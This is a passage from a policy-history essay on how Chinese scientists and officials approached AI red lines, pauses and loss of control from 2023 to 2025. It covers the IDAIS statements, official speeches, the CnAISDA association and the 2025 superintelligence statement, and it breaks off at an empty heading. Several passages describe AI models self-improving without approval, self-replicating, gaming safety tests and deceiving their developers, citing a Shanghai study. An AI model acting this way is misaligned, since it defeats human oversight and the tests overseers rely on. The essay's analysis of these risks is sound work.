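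IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories, 15 of them at Chinese institutions. Two came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that advises on policy and works on AI standards. One was Wei Kai, the director of its AI institute. The two were probably closer to the bodies that write China's rules than any earlier dialogue signatories. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended but is not on the list, although two of his researchers are. As in Beijing, the group then presented its statement to senior officials and technology executives.

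### One laboratory under a red line and under a pause

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory in Beijing has just finished training a new model. During routine tests, engineers give it a programming task on an isolated computer cluster. Without anyone's approval, the model writes a training script, uses it to produce a better version of itself and starts on a third version.

The laboratory breaches the red lines as soon as the test shows the ability, even if the cluster was isolated and nobody came to harm. The Oxford shutdown rule then requires it to terminate the model immediately, along with the improved version and any backups. The regulator, which already has the model on its register, would check that this had happened. The laboratory may train a replacement but must convince the regulator that the new model cannot do the same thing. Its competitors carry on as before unless their models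 turn out to have the same ability.

Suppose instead that every laboratory has agreed to the pause proposed in March 2023, and that this one finished training its model, which is more powerful than GPT-4, the day before the pause began. The test result has no effect, because the pause depends on how powerful a system is, not on what anyone discovers about it. The laboratory has to stop the model from improving itself further, because that would count as training another system above the threshold. But it can keep the model, run it and sell access to it. Every other laboratory working above the threshold also has to stop training, even if its models behave well. After six months, the laboratory may resume work on the same model, with the same ability, unless somebody has extended the pause.

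If the pause had started earlier, the laboratory would not have trained the model, and the dangerous ability would not have existed for at least those six months. A red line cannot achieve this, because someone has to at least partly build the model before a test can reveal what it does.

| | Red line, with the Oxford shutdown rule | Pause of March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The model can improve itself without approval | A training run would produce a system more powerful than GPT-4 |
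| What the laboratory must do | Shut down the model and all copies | Stop training, but it may keep using existing models |
| Who decides | A national regulator, following international standards | The laboratories by agreement, or governments if they cannot agree |
| Evidence needed | Test results, then a demonstration that the replacement is safe | An estimate of the system's power, for example from the computation used |
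| Effect on other laboratories | None, unless their models also cross the line | All stop training above the threshold |
| When work can resume | When the regulator accepts the demonstration | After at least six months |

### Is a red line a pause triggered by evidence?

On this comparison, one could call a red line a pause that lasts until there is evidence. That is nearly right for the laboratory in the example, which has to stop work on its best model for a reason that outsiders can examine and cannot resume just because a date has passed.

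The description fits the rest of the industry poorly. If a regulator shuts down one model, the developer's competitors aren't delayed, and they may be weeks away from the same discovery. The evidence also arrives late, and the engineers in the example were lucky that the ability appeared in an isolated test rather than after release.

The Oxford and Venice signatories also put the burden of proof on developers. They wanted a developer to demonstrate beforehand that a system was free of faults, as well as to stop when somebody found one. When the Oxford statement came out, Bengio called on developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" their systems. Russell agreed, according to CHAI, saying that "if they cannot do that, they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." If regulators took this literally and no developer could supply the demonstration,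 all frontier training would stop until the science made one possible. That would be much harsher than a six-month pause, and closer to a conditional prohibition applied to each model in turn.

A regulator could also accept a standard report from the developer and let training continue almost without interruption, so the effect of a red line depends on how much proof the regulator demands. At Oxford, all four Chinese signatories and their Western colleagues endorsed a text that requires developers to get approval but does not set the level of proof. A scientist who wants a halt and one who wants better testing can both sign such a text in good faith.

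### The problem of agreed tests

The most common practical objection to red lines is that they mean little without an agreed way to tell whether a model has crossed them. The Beijing statement is open to this objection. It bars a system from gaining power "unduly", helping weapon designers "substantially" or deceiving its makers "consistently", but it attaches no numbers to these words.

Even the fairly concrete rule on self-improvement leaves a lot open. The model in the example trained a better version of itself, but another might only rewrite the instructions it works from, or write code that engineers later use to train its successor. Two teams could also test the same model and disagree because one gave it more time or better tools. It is also unclear whether the rule applies to the model alone or to the model together with its safeguards. In the first case, the laboratory would have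 to retrain the model at great expense. In the second, engineers could comply in an afternoon by removing the model's access to the training cluster.

The Beijing signatories wanted working tests before there was a real risk of any model crossing a red line. They put the burden of proof on developers, who could offer rigorous experiments, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs. Under this approach, a dispute about the tests should keep a model off the market, provided that the regulator is prepared to refuse it, whereas the model would stay in use if the regulator had to prove that it was over the line.

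Proofs are not available for now because, as Yao told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July 2025, AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design (Jin (2025), in *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). That leaves experiments, which are less reliable if the Shanghai claim is right. A model that tends to undermine its creators' controls may also behave well during a test because it has recognised the test. The rule against deception is meant to protect the evidence that models follow the other rules. It is probably the hardest rule to check, because a model that deceives successfully looks the same as one that obeys the rule.

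Some Chinese researchers have started on the tests anyway. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework for general-purpose models. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers that include self-replication, strategic deception and uncontrolled AI research by AI. The accompanying technical report covers 18 advanced models. In the example, an early warning would have let the regulator step in while the model still needed some help from people. But no government, including China's, has to accept the framework's thresholds.

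The objection is therefore strong against the view that governments could have enforced the Beijing list in 2024. It is weaker against red lines as an idea, because the pause had a measurement problem too. Training computation is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of whether a model can copy itself or lie. The dialogue scientists later moved towards something simpler to apply. In the London statement of April 2026, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces in full, they asked for cyber capability thresholds that would trigger testing and a delayed release.

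### Who signed the letter and who joined the dialogues

Twenty-five Chinese participants signed at least one of the first four statements.

| Institution | Signatories and the statements they signed |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang (all four, with the doubt about Zhang in Venice); Xue Lan (Beijing, Venice, Shanghai); He Tianxing (Venice, Shanghai); Xu Wei (Shanghai) |
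| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi (Oxford, Beijing, Venice) |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Zhang Hongjiang (Oxford, Beijing, Venice); Wang Zhongyuan (Beijing, Venice); Huang Tiejun (Beijing) |
| Peking University | Yang Yaodong (Beijing, Venice) |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Lu Chaochao (Venice, Shanghai); Yang Chao (Venice); Fu Jie (Shanghai) |
| Fudan University | Gao Qiqi and Pan Xudong (Shanghai) |
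| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Wei Kai and Hu Naying (Shanghai) |
| Companies and investors | Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI, Li Hang of ByteDance and Tian Suning of China Broadband Capital (Beijing); Tian Tian of RealAI (Beijing, Shanghai); Tang Jie of Zhipu AI (Venice); Zhu Yibo of StepFun (Shanghai) |
| Concordia AI | Brian Tse (Shanghai) |
| No institution listed | Fu Ying (Beijing, Venice, Shanghai) |

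Of these 25, only Zeng is among the six people who confirmed to journalists in 2023 that they had signed the pause letter. Others may have signed without saying so. Zeng signed three of the four statements. He is not on the Shanghai list, but he may not have been there, so his absence does not show that he changed his mind.

Several Western participants had already supported a pause when they endorsed red lines. Bengio and Russell, who helped to found the dialogues, had both signed the pause letter, and Max Tegmark, who signed the Oxford and Shanghai statements, is president of the Future of Life Institute, which launched it. Nearly all the Chinese participants, by contrast, endorsed red lines without first publicly asking for a pause.

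Their published remarks may partly explain why. In the release that carried Russell's "Full stop", Ya-Qin Zhang called on governments and companies to "invest heavily in frontier AI safety research and engineering", and Yao hoped that the world would work together to "ensure the safe progress of AI". All four convenors had signed the same statement, but the two Westerners talked about what developers must not build, while the two Chinese convenors talked about what everyone should fund and achieve. A press office selected these single sentences, so they are weak evidence, but Yao's 2025 interview suggests the same emphasis. He expected general-purpose AI to bring many commercial applications and thought this made safety work even more important.

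Huang Tiejun's and Tang Jie's views on a pause are harder to determine. IDAIS's page lists their posts but no personal comments, and the statements they signed do not discuss a pause in training. Someone could sign the Beijing or Venice text while rejecting a pause, thinking it impractical, or having given it little thought. The two men's jobs suggest a motive for preferring red lines to a pause, since Huang chaired a state-backed laboratory that trains large models and Tang was the chief scientist of a company that sells them. A halt at the frontier would sooner or later have applied to both organizations, while the red lines would stop only models that neither would want to sell, such as ones that copied themselves or helped someone build a weapon.

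The same is true of the people from ByteDance and StepFun, which probably explains why they could sign even though leading Chinese companies had refused a slowdown in 2023.

Anybody could sign the letter on a website, but the dialogues were small meetings whose organisers chose people with senior posts. The letter's five other confirmed signatories may never have been invited to a dialogue.

The more senior group was better placed to influence institutions. The China AI Safety and Development Association is the network that now represents China among foreign AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it back to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, and counts their appearances in international forums as part of its history. In Beijing in 2024 and again in Shanghai in 2025, these scientists asked officials for red lines but not for a general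 pause.

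## Loss of control in official speeches and new institutions, 2023 to July 2025

Chinese officials were talking about AI that escapes human control before the dialogue scientists had written any red lines. On 18 July 2023, three months before the Oxford meeting, the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI. Britain chaired it and invited two outside experts: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi, who had already signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, spoke later in the meeting. The Security Council's verbatim record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), shows how a Chinese supporter of a pause and a Chinese official described the same danger on the same morning.

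### The stop button

Zeng told the Council that he was giving his personal view. As in his newspaper interview that May, he described existing AI as a set of tools that seem intelligent but understand nothing. He still warned that both "near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of causing human extinction", because people had not yet found a way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses. Such AI, he said, would not even know what death was. He added that nobody had yet given a superintelligence "any practical reasons why it should protect humankind", and that finding a solution might take decades.

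Despite that diagnosis, Zeng asked only for human control over all AI-enabled weapons, human responsibility for the final decision on nuclear weapons, and a Security Council working group on AI. He did not ask for a pause in training, although the six-month pause he had supported in March would have lasted until late September. According to MIRI, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* printed his briefing the next day, including its warning about superintelligence and extinction.

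Zhang Jun's speech was more guarded. He said ethical principles should keep AI from bolting like a wild horse, and he called safety "the bottom line that must be upheld". He urged governments to set up "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" and to test AI throughout its life cycle, so that no danger would slip out of people's hands and they could always press a button at critical moments.

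At the 2023 Security Council briefing on AI, Ambassador Zhang spoke in Chinese, and the UN's Chinese record has *tingzhi jian*, a stop button. A pause would have been *zanting*. The English text from China's own mission, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, also has "stop button". The UN's translators wrote "pause button" in the English record, which in the summer of 2023 made his remarks sound like an echo of the open letter calling for a pause.

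A stop button is for a machine that already exists, but Zhang was talking about the whole life cycle of AI, so he may have wanted people to be able to halt a training run too. Even so, he asked for the ability to stop AI in an emergency, while the pause letter asked laboratories to stop when nothing had gone wrong. He came closer to the letter when he said that leading technology companies should "avoid developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences". Taken literally, that covers development, but Zhang set no threshold and did not identify the technologies. Most of the leading companies in 2023 were American, and in the same speech he accused certain developed countries of maliciously obstructing the technological progress of others. He also promised that China would "continue to prioritize development".

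### From Xi's initiative to the Third Plenum

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in his speech at the Belt and Road Forum on 18 October 2023 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days later, China's UN ambassador sent it to the Secretary-General for circulation to all member states (Zhang, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023).

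The full version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states that research and development bodies should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The phrase appears in a sentence about making AI more explainable, its data more accurate and its behaviour easier to trace, so human control is one of several qualities that a good product should have. People can presumably switch off a system that they always control, so the clause implies something like Zhang's button, but it does not require a regulator to check or set a penalty for developers that fail to comply.

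Most of the remaining text favours more development. It says that all countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI", that companies should share their technology as open source, and that nobody should disrupt the AI supply chain, a complaint aimed at American export controls. The ministry did not propose a temporary halt for the leading laboratories, though one would not strictly have infringed the equal right to develop, because countries that were behind could have gone on training.

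Two weeks later China joined the United States, Britain and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments noted that frontier AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to study the danger and cooperate on it. Official language in China stayed milder. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), published that July, refers to "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness", a list that Chinese officials used again a year later.

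The strongest domestic text of the period was the resolution of the Third Plenum, a meeting of the party's Central Committee that traditionally deals with economic reform. The committee adopted it on 18 July 2024, two weeks after the Shanghai declaration, and published it three days later (CGTN, *Resolution of CPC Central Committee on further deepening reform comprehensively*, 2024). One of its goals was an AI *anquan* supervision system. Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) translated this as "AI security supervision system", while *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), has "AI safety supervision and regulation system". Both are correct because *anquan* means both safety and security, but the choice affects whether the goal can be read as covering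 loss of control.

The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) took the resolution as Xi's "clearest signal yet" that he shared the worries of those who fear catastrophe. The resolution lists AI alongside biohazards and natural disasters, and the magazine thought restrictions on AI research might follow. It also cited a letter in which Xi praised Andrew Yao's work that June, and a study guide for party cadres, reportedly edited by Xi, which says China should "abandon uninhibited growth" that sacrifices safety. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) agreed that AI safety had risen quickly on the party's agenda, and noted that Politburo members and prominent scientists had recently acknowledged that AI could be disastrous for humanity.

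The resolution is weak evidence of concern about losing control of AI. The AI supervision system is one of 300 reform measures due by 2029, according to *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The resolution does not specify which risks the system would cover. Singer and colleagues report that the party's official explanation mentions employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. They also found a *People's Daily* article on the same goal by a senior official in Jiangsu province, who called for research on the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models". At least one official therefore understood the goal to cover the scientists' concerns, but he held a provincial post and was writing a commentary. The objection in the study guide is to growth at the expense of safety, which leaves room for any growth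 that officials consider safe.

### Nuclear weapons, Davos and the action plan

In November 2024 Xi and the outgoing American president, Joe Biden, agreed publicly that AI should not control nuclear weapons. This is a red line in the strict sense, and it doesn't restrict the training of any model, so a laboratory could comply while building superintelligence. Zeng had asked for the same thing at a Security Council meeting sixteen months earlier, but so had the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, in his opening speech.

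Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025 that if countries continued their "reckless competition", the world would see a "gray rhino", an obvious and severe danger that people ignore. He called for robust rules under the UN so that AI would become "Ali Baba's treasure cave" rather than a "Pandora's Box". China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, used the Pandora image again in March.

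Of the official speeches up to July 2025, Ding's came closest to the worry behind the pause letter, that competition was driving developers to take risks. But he proposed talks about rules and did not ask anyone to train more slowly. His complaint about competition also suited China, which wanted Washington to relax its restrictions on chips, so it's hard to tell how much of the complaint was about the technology.

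In April the Politburo held its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". An emergency response might well include shutting down a system, though the quoted wording doesn't specify this. *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, concluded from the session that China believed it could win the competition with the United States by using AI across its economy, without racing to build human-level AI. If that is right, a halt to frontier development would hurt China less than the United States, since Chinese firms could use the time to apply existing models. No official used that argument for a halt in any of these speeches.

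Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that the upcoming World AI Conference in Shanghai would be an early test of how seriously Chinese leaders took frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. On 26 July the conference published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (full text in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). In his speech there, Premier Li Qiang called for a global governance framework "as soon as possible".

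The tenth of the plan's thirteen points covers safety. It recommends timely risk assessment, different levels of management for different risks, testing, and emergency response to "AI safety risks and threats". In the second point, governments promise to encourage "bold experimentation and exploration", and much of the rest concerns infrastructure, data and help for poorer countries. "Controllability" appears twice, both times in a stock list. The plan omits the 2023 requirement that AI always remain under human control and does not mention red lines. The day before the plan's release, scientists at the fourth dialogue had finished their meeting in the same city and declared that some AI systems could already undermine their creators' control. Officials had surely settled the plan's wording by then, so the omissions were not a response to the scientists. The result was still disappointing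 by the standard that Singer and colleagues had proposed. Xi did speak of "loss of control" at the same conference a year later.

| Date | Speaker or text | Stopping a deployed system | Halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Zhang Jun at the Security Council | Yes, through a "stop button" | No general halt; companies should avoid "risky technologies" |
| 18 October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Implied by "human control" | No; equal rights to develop AI |
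| 18 July 2024 | Third Plenum resolution | Unspecified | No |
| November 2024 | Xi and Biden | No; AI must not control nuclear weapons | No |
| 21 January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang at Davos | No | No; a warning against "reckless competition" |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Possibly, as an "emergency response" | No |
| 26 July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Possibly, as an "emergency response" | No; "bold experimentation" |

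### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

While officials were adding these phrases to their speeches, several of the dialogue scientists were building an organisation. Britain and the United States had announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities, at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Chinese experts wanted a counterpart, and several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea when Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute raised it at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference in June 2024.

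In the following months, institutions in Beijing and Shanghai put themselves forward, and websites appeared that purported to belong to a Chinese safety institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September, one of his slides at the UN mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to the foreign institutes. The body that finally emerged, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), has the name from that slide in Chinese, so development comes before safety in its Chinese name but after it in English. Singer and colleagues suspect that the organisers wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

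The association launched publicly in February 2025, at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. MIRI's founding date of June 2025 must be wrong, because Fu Ying announced the association in the *South China Morning Post* on 12 February, and Silicon UK (2025) mentioned China's official "AI Development and Safety Network" in an article that same week. The June date may come from the Carnegie study, published on 16 June, which MIRI cites for the leaders' names. It is unknown when the members agreed to work together, but the slide suggests it was before September 2024.

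CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and the China Center for Information Industry Development, an industry ministry body with little previous connection to AI. Its phone number and address are at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues found that it had no staff of its own, no research teams and no separate budget, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 employees. CnAISDA's website was only in English.

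The China AI Safety and Development Association represents China in talks with foreign institutes and advises the government. It does not test models, though some of its members do, and it has no power to license a model or stop a training run. Fu Ying wrote that the government had supported its establishment, but did not say which ministry was involved. Singer and colleagues think it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body. They doubt that fear of catastrophe was the main reason for the government's backing, and put more weight on Beijing's wish for a seat in international discussions.

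The four people who stand out among those who built it had all signed IDAIS statements. It does not seem to have a formal secretariat, so "leaders" is a loose term for them.

- Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, became its public champion, although its website does not mention her. She heads a centre for international security at Tsinghua that has long held discussions on AI with American think tanks.
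- Andrew Yao is the most senior scientist of the four and one of the bluntest. He told the 2024 World AI Conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".
- Xue Lan has advised the State Council and the science ministry. He also runs the Tsinghua institute that co-hosted the Paris launch.
- Zeng Yi runs the Beijing safety institute and sat on the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report, the review of evidence that Yoshua Bengio led after Bletchley.

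The overlap with IDAIS arose because both projects needed people whom foreign scientists would take seriously and Chinese officials trusted, and China has few of them. The hosts overlapped as well. Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted the Paris launch and, five months later, the Shanghai dialogue. The Beijing Academy had co-hosted the March 2024 dialogue.

CnAISDA took up some of the dialogues' ideas. In a document it handed out in Paris, it called for scientific agreement on "risks and red lines" and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival. The Chinese version is softer, since it mentions early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds. In both versions, the signatories want the world to be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models once they have been built, but none of the six proposals would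 limit training.

### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio in Paris

Fu and Bengio had a prickly conversation on a panel in the week of the summit. Fu thanked Bengio for the International AI Safety Report but said it was "very, very long", at more than 400 pages in Chinese, and that she had not finished it. She explained that the name of China's network was meant to emphasise collaboration, which Silicon UK took as a dig at the AI safety institutes. She also regretted that relations between the United States and China were deteriorating just as the science was advancing rapidly, making it harder to manage the risks together.

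Fu and Bengio's substantive disagreement was about open models, which anyone can download and run. Fu argued that they were safer because outsiders can inspect them and find the faults. Bengio replied that they were easier to exploit, though he conceded that problems were easier to spot in a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek than in OpenAI's closed ChatGPT.

Both had a point, but their disagreement matters more for the ability to shut down AI than either seems to have acknowledged. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can switch off one that thousands of people have downloaded. Bengio and the other signatories at Oxford had demanded that a dangerous system be shut down along with every copy, which is nearly impossible with an open model. Chinese policy favoured both open-source sharing and human control, which the 2023 initiative recommends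 in consecutive paragraphs. Fu's defence of openness also matched the commercial interest of China's best-known developers.

### Whose words were they?

There is some evidence, though not proof, that officials listened to the scientists' warnings. Singer and colleagues suggest that the CnAISDA group "may be influencing" the leadership, citing mainly the Politburo session of April 2025. A ChinaTalk analysis found Xi's language on AI risk at that session more specific than before, and close to the documents that CnAISDA had circulated in Paris two months earlier.

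The wording is similar, but the key phrases are older than the Paris documents. Zhang Jun asked for "risk warning and response mechanisms" in July 2023, nineteen months before the launch and three months before the first dialogue. In 2024 the party listed AI alongside natural disasters and biohazards, and any government sets up monitoring, warnings and emergency response for floods and epidemics. Officials who had decided to treat AI as a public hazard would have arrived at this wording on their own. Zheng Nanning, the scholar who lectured to the Politburo in April 2025, did not sign any of the first four IDAIS statements.

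Scientists have a better claim to have influenced the official language on "human control". In 2021 the science ministry published ethical norms for AI, written by an advisory committee chaired by Xue Lan, that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Nearly the same phrase appeared in Xi's initiative two years later, about two weeks before the first IDAIS statement, so it could have come from Xue's committee but not from the dialogues. Even if it did come from the committee, it isn't clear that scientists persuaded officials of anything, because the committee worked for the ministry and its members may have been writing down what the ministry already wanted.

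Chinese officials also heard these ideas abroad. Guterres talked about existential risk at the 2023 Security Council meeting, and Chinese diplomats helped negotiate the Bletchley Declaration. Zeng, the British government or ChatGPT might have prompted a Chinese official to start worrying about frontier AI in late 2023.

A dated advisory report by Yao or Xue containing an unusual phrase that appeared in a speech some months later would be strong evidence of influence. Earlier use of the phrase by officials would be evidence against it. Ordinary words such as "controllable" are no help, so the comparison has to rely on terms that only the scientists used, such as red lines for self-replication or tests for deception. Zhang's speech, the 2023 initiative and the 2025 action plan contain neither of these, and they do not mention extinction or superintelligence.

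The phrase "AI safety as a global public good" can be traced from a Chinese paper to an international statement. Xue was the lead drafter of the paper on that theme, which several Chinese institutions published in July 2024. In September he signed an IDAIS statement in Venice with almost the same title. Comparable documents for the official speeches, if they exist, are in files that outsiders cannot read.

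The timing of Xi's letter to Yao is weaker evidence of Yao's influence on the Third Plenum resolution than it looks. The letter came about a month before the plenum, and the party is unlikely to have written a resolution with 300 measures in that time. Xi was congratulating a famous scientist on his career, so the letter is better evidence of Yao's standing than of the success of any particular warning.

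On present evidence, the scholars probably helped establish "human control" as an official phrase and supplied Beijing's representatives abroad, but officials could have introduced the language about warnings and emergencies on their own. Neither the scholars nor the officials were likely to bring a pause into official language. The Chinese scientists with the best access to the leadership were asking for testing, red lines and international cooperation. Zeng, the only one of them known to have signed the pause letter, asked for a working group when he addressed the Security Council.

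## The superintelligence statement of October 2025 and its Chinese signatories

In the autumn of 2025, two international appeals asked Chinese scientists to support stronger measures than the dialogue statements had. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched on 22 September, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. A month later, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Yao signed both. No Chinese scientist of his standing is known to have previously signed a demand for a halt.

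### The red lines call and its deadline

The red lines that the scientists wrote in Beijing in March 2024 had no deadline. The global call set one, and by signing it Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi asked their own government and all others to accept enforceable limits within about fifteen months. Zeng is the only one of the four whose reasons the organisers published. He wrote that red lines need "unity of knowing and acting, both from human and from AI". The phrase comes from the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming, who held that people who know what is right but fail to do it do not really know it. By that standard, governments that talk about loss of control without legislating against it would not really understand the problem.

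The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Zeng's institute and Z.ai signed, as did the Shanghai AI Research Institute, which is separate from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Z.ai and the Shanghai institute appear after the alphabetical part of the list, so they probably joined after the launch. Even a Chinese ministry that liked the text would have found signing awkward, because the list identifies Audrey Tang as Taiwan's Cyber Ambassador and Beijing does not accept that Taiwan can have ambassadors.

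The organisers suggested a timetable that was less ambitious than their deadline, because it would have led only to the start of treaty talks by the end of 2026. States would endorse some first red lines at the AI summit in India in February, and a UN dialogue in Geneva would define them in July. By December, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of ministers would open them.

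By the summer of 2026 the organisers reported contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in five countries. Participants kept naming the same six dangers, including loss of control, cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. But the only event they report from the India summit is one of their own workshops, and they report no endorsement by states. Besides UNESCO, they name eight governments and international bodies whose representatives attended the workshops. Neither China nor the United States is among them. They also count Premier Li Qiang among the leaders who support binding international guardrails. If they mean his Shanghai speech of July 2025, that is a generous reading, since the action plan published the same day did not mention red lines.

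The United States had rejected the whole approach two days after the launch. At the Security Council on 24 September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said his country would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to govern AI centrally. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the same meeting that AI should be kept under human control at all times. He also urged the major powers to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which is close to one of the call's examples. The newsletter's summary does not mention the call or its deadline. The American refusal also meant that Beijing risked little by speaking up for UN governance, because there was little prospect of a treaty it would have to obey.

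A government that took the call's example on self-replication literally would have had to act at once. The newsletter reports that between June and September 2025, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a test of self-replication on 21 language models. The test used two situations in which replication might seem useful, such as a sudden rise in system load or a cut in computing resources. The researchers checked whether each model identified a need to intervene, formed the intention to replicate, made a working copy and verified that the copy had done its job. More than half of the models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. The situations were staged, and a model can show this tendency without completing all four steps. Still, it is hard to see how a regulator could adopt this red line without first deciding what to do about models already in use.

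### The Chinese names on the prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared on 22 October. RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025) put the number of signatories that day at more than 700, while Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* put it at more than 800. By July 2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

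The institute or the press has named three of the Chinese signatories. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter lists Yao among the scientists and "Peng Zhang" (Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu AI, or Z.ai) among the company executives. Asia Business Daily names Yao and Zhang Yaqin, who signs in English as Ya-Qin Zhang. That report is the only source for Zhang Yaqin's signature, but he had already signed the extinction statement and the red lines call, so it fits his record.

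Neither publication mentions Zeng Yi or Xue Lan. MIRI's list of appeals that Zeng had signed includes the pause letter and the extinction statement but not the October statement, which MIRI had good reason to include because it was collecting evidence of Chinese concern. This is only weak evidence that he didn't sign, because the newsletter and the newspaper named a few famous people from a very long list and MIRI may have overlooked the statement. Even so, signing the red lines call a month earlier is not enough to count Zeng and Xue as supporters of a prohibition.

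| Person | Red lines call, September 2025 | Prohibition, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Signed | Signed, according to the institute and Asia Business Daily |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Signed | Signed, according to Asia Business Daily |
| Zhang Peng | His company signed | Signed, according to the institute |
| Zeng Yi | Signed, as did his institute | Unconfirmed |
| Xue Lan | Signed | Unconfirmed |

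All three confirmed signatories have ties to Tsinghua University. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang are professors there, and Zhipu began as a Tsinghua spin-off in 2019, so personal acquaintance may have mattered as much as institutional position. Yao's signature carries the most weight because he is China's only Turing Award winner, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, and helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association.

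The institute published many signatories' reasons for signing, but none from signatories in China. Its launch release, by Hardin, quotes thirteen people, including Prince Harry, two evangelical leaders and two actors. The closest thing to a reason from Yao is a warning he gave four months earlier. MIRI quotes him as saying that once large models are intelligent enough, "they will deceive people", and calling for attention to "existential risks". That belief is a good reason to prefer a prohibition to red lines, because a deceptive model could pass the tests that red lines depend on, while a prohibition would apply before there was a model to test.

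### What a ban asks of its signatories

Several people building frontier AI signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement of May 2023, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. When the institute later compared eight leading developers, it found that nobody in the corporate leadership of those three companies had signed the October statement. A more likely explanation than fading concern is that signing a call for a ban would have committed them to opposing their own companies' plans.

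The ban also goes further than the red lines call that Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang had just signed. The call's example on self-improvement requires only human authorisation, so a laboratory could authorise repeated rounds of improvement until it had a superintelligence. As long as people could still switch the system off, the laboratory would have broken neither that rule nor the one on termination. The October statement would forbid the project, however carefully supervised, unless scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it.

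The two conditions, scientific consensus and strong public support, would have odd effects in China. Scientists there advise the officials who make decisions, but requiring scientific consensus would give people like Yao something close to a veto. Requiring strong public support is even more delicate. China has no vote or independent polling on such a question, and the party already claims to represent the public, so it could declare that the support existed. Foreign readers would probably understand the condition differently. The statement doesn't say how to measure support, which may have made it easier for Chinese scientists to sign. Signing a demand for a referendum would have been much riskier for them.

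The statement did not oppose most of what the Chinese government wants from AI. It begins by praising AI tools that could bring health and prosperity, and criticizes companies that aim to build AI that surpasses people at essentially everything. A Chinese scientist could support AI in hospitals, factories and schools, as official policy does, and sign without contradiction. In this respect the statement was easier to sign than the pause letter, which targeted the general-purpose models that Chinese companies wanted to build.

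### Zhang Peng

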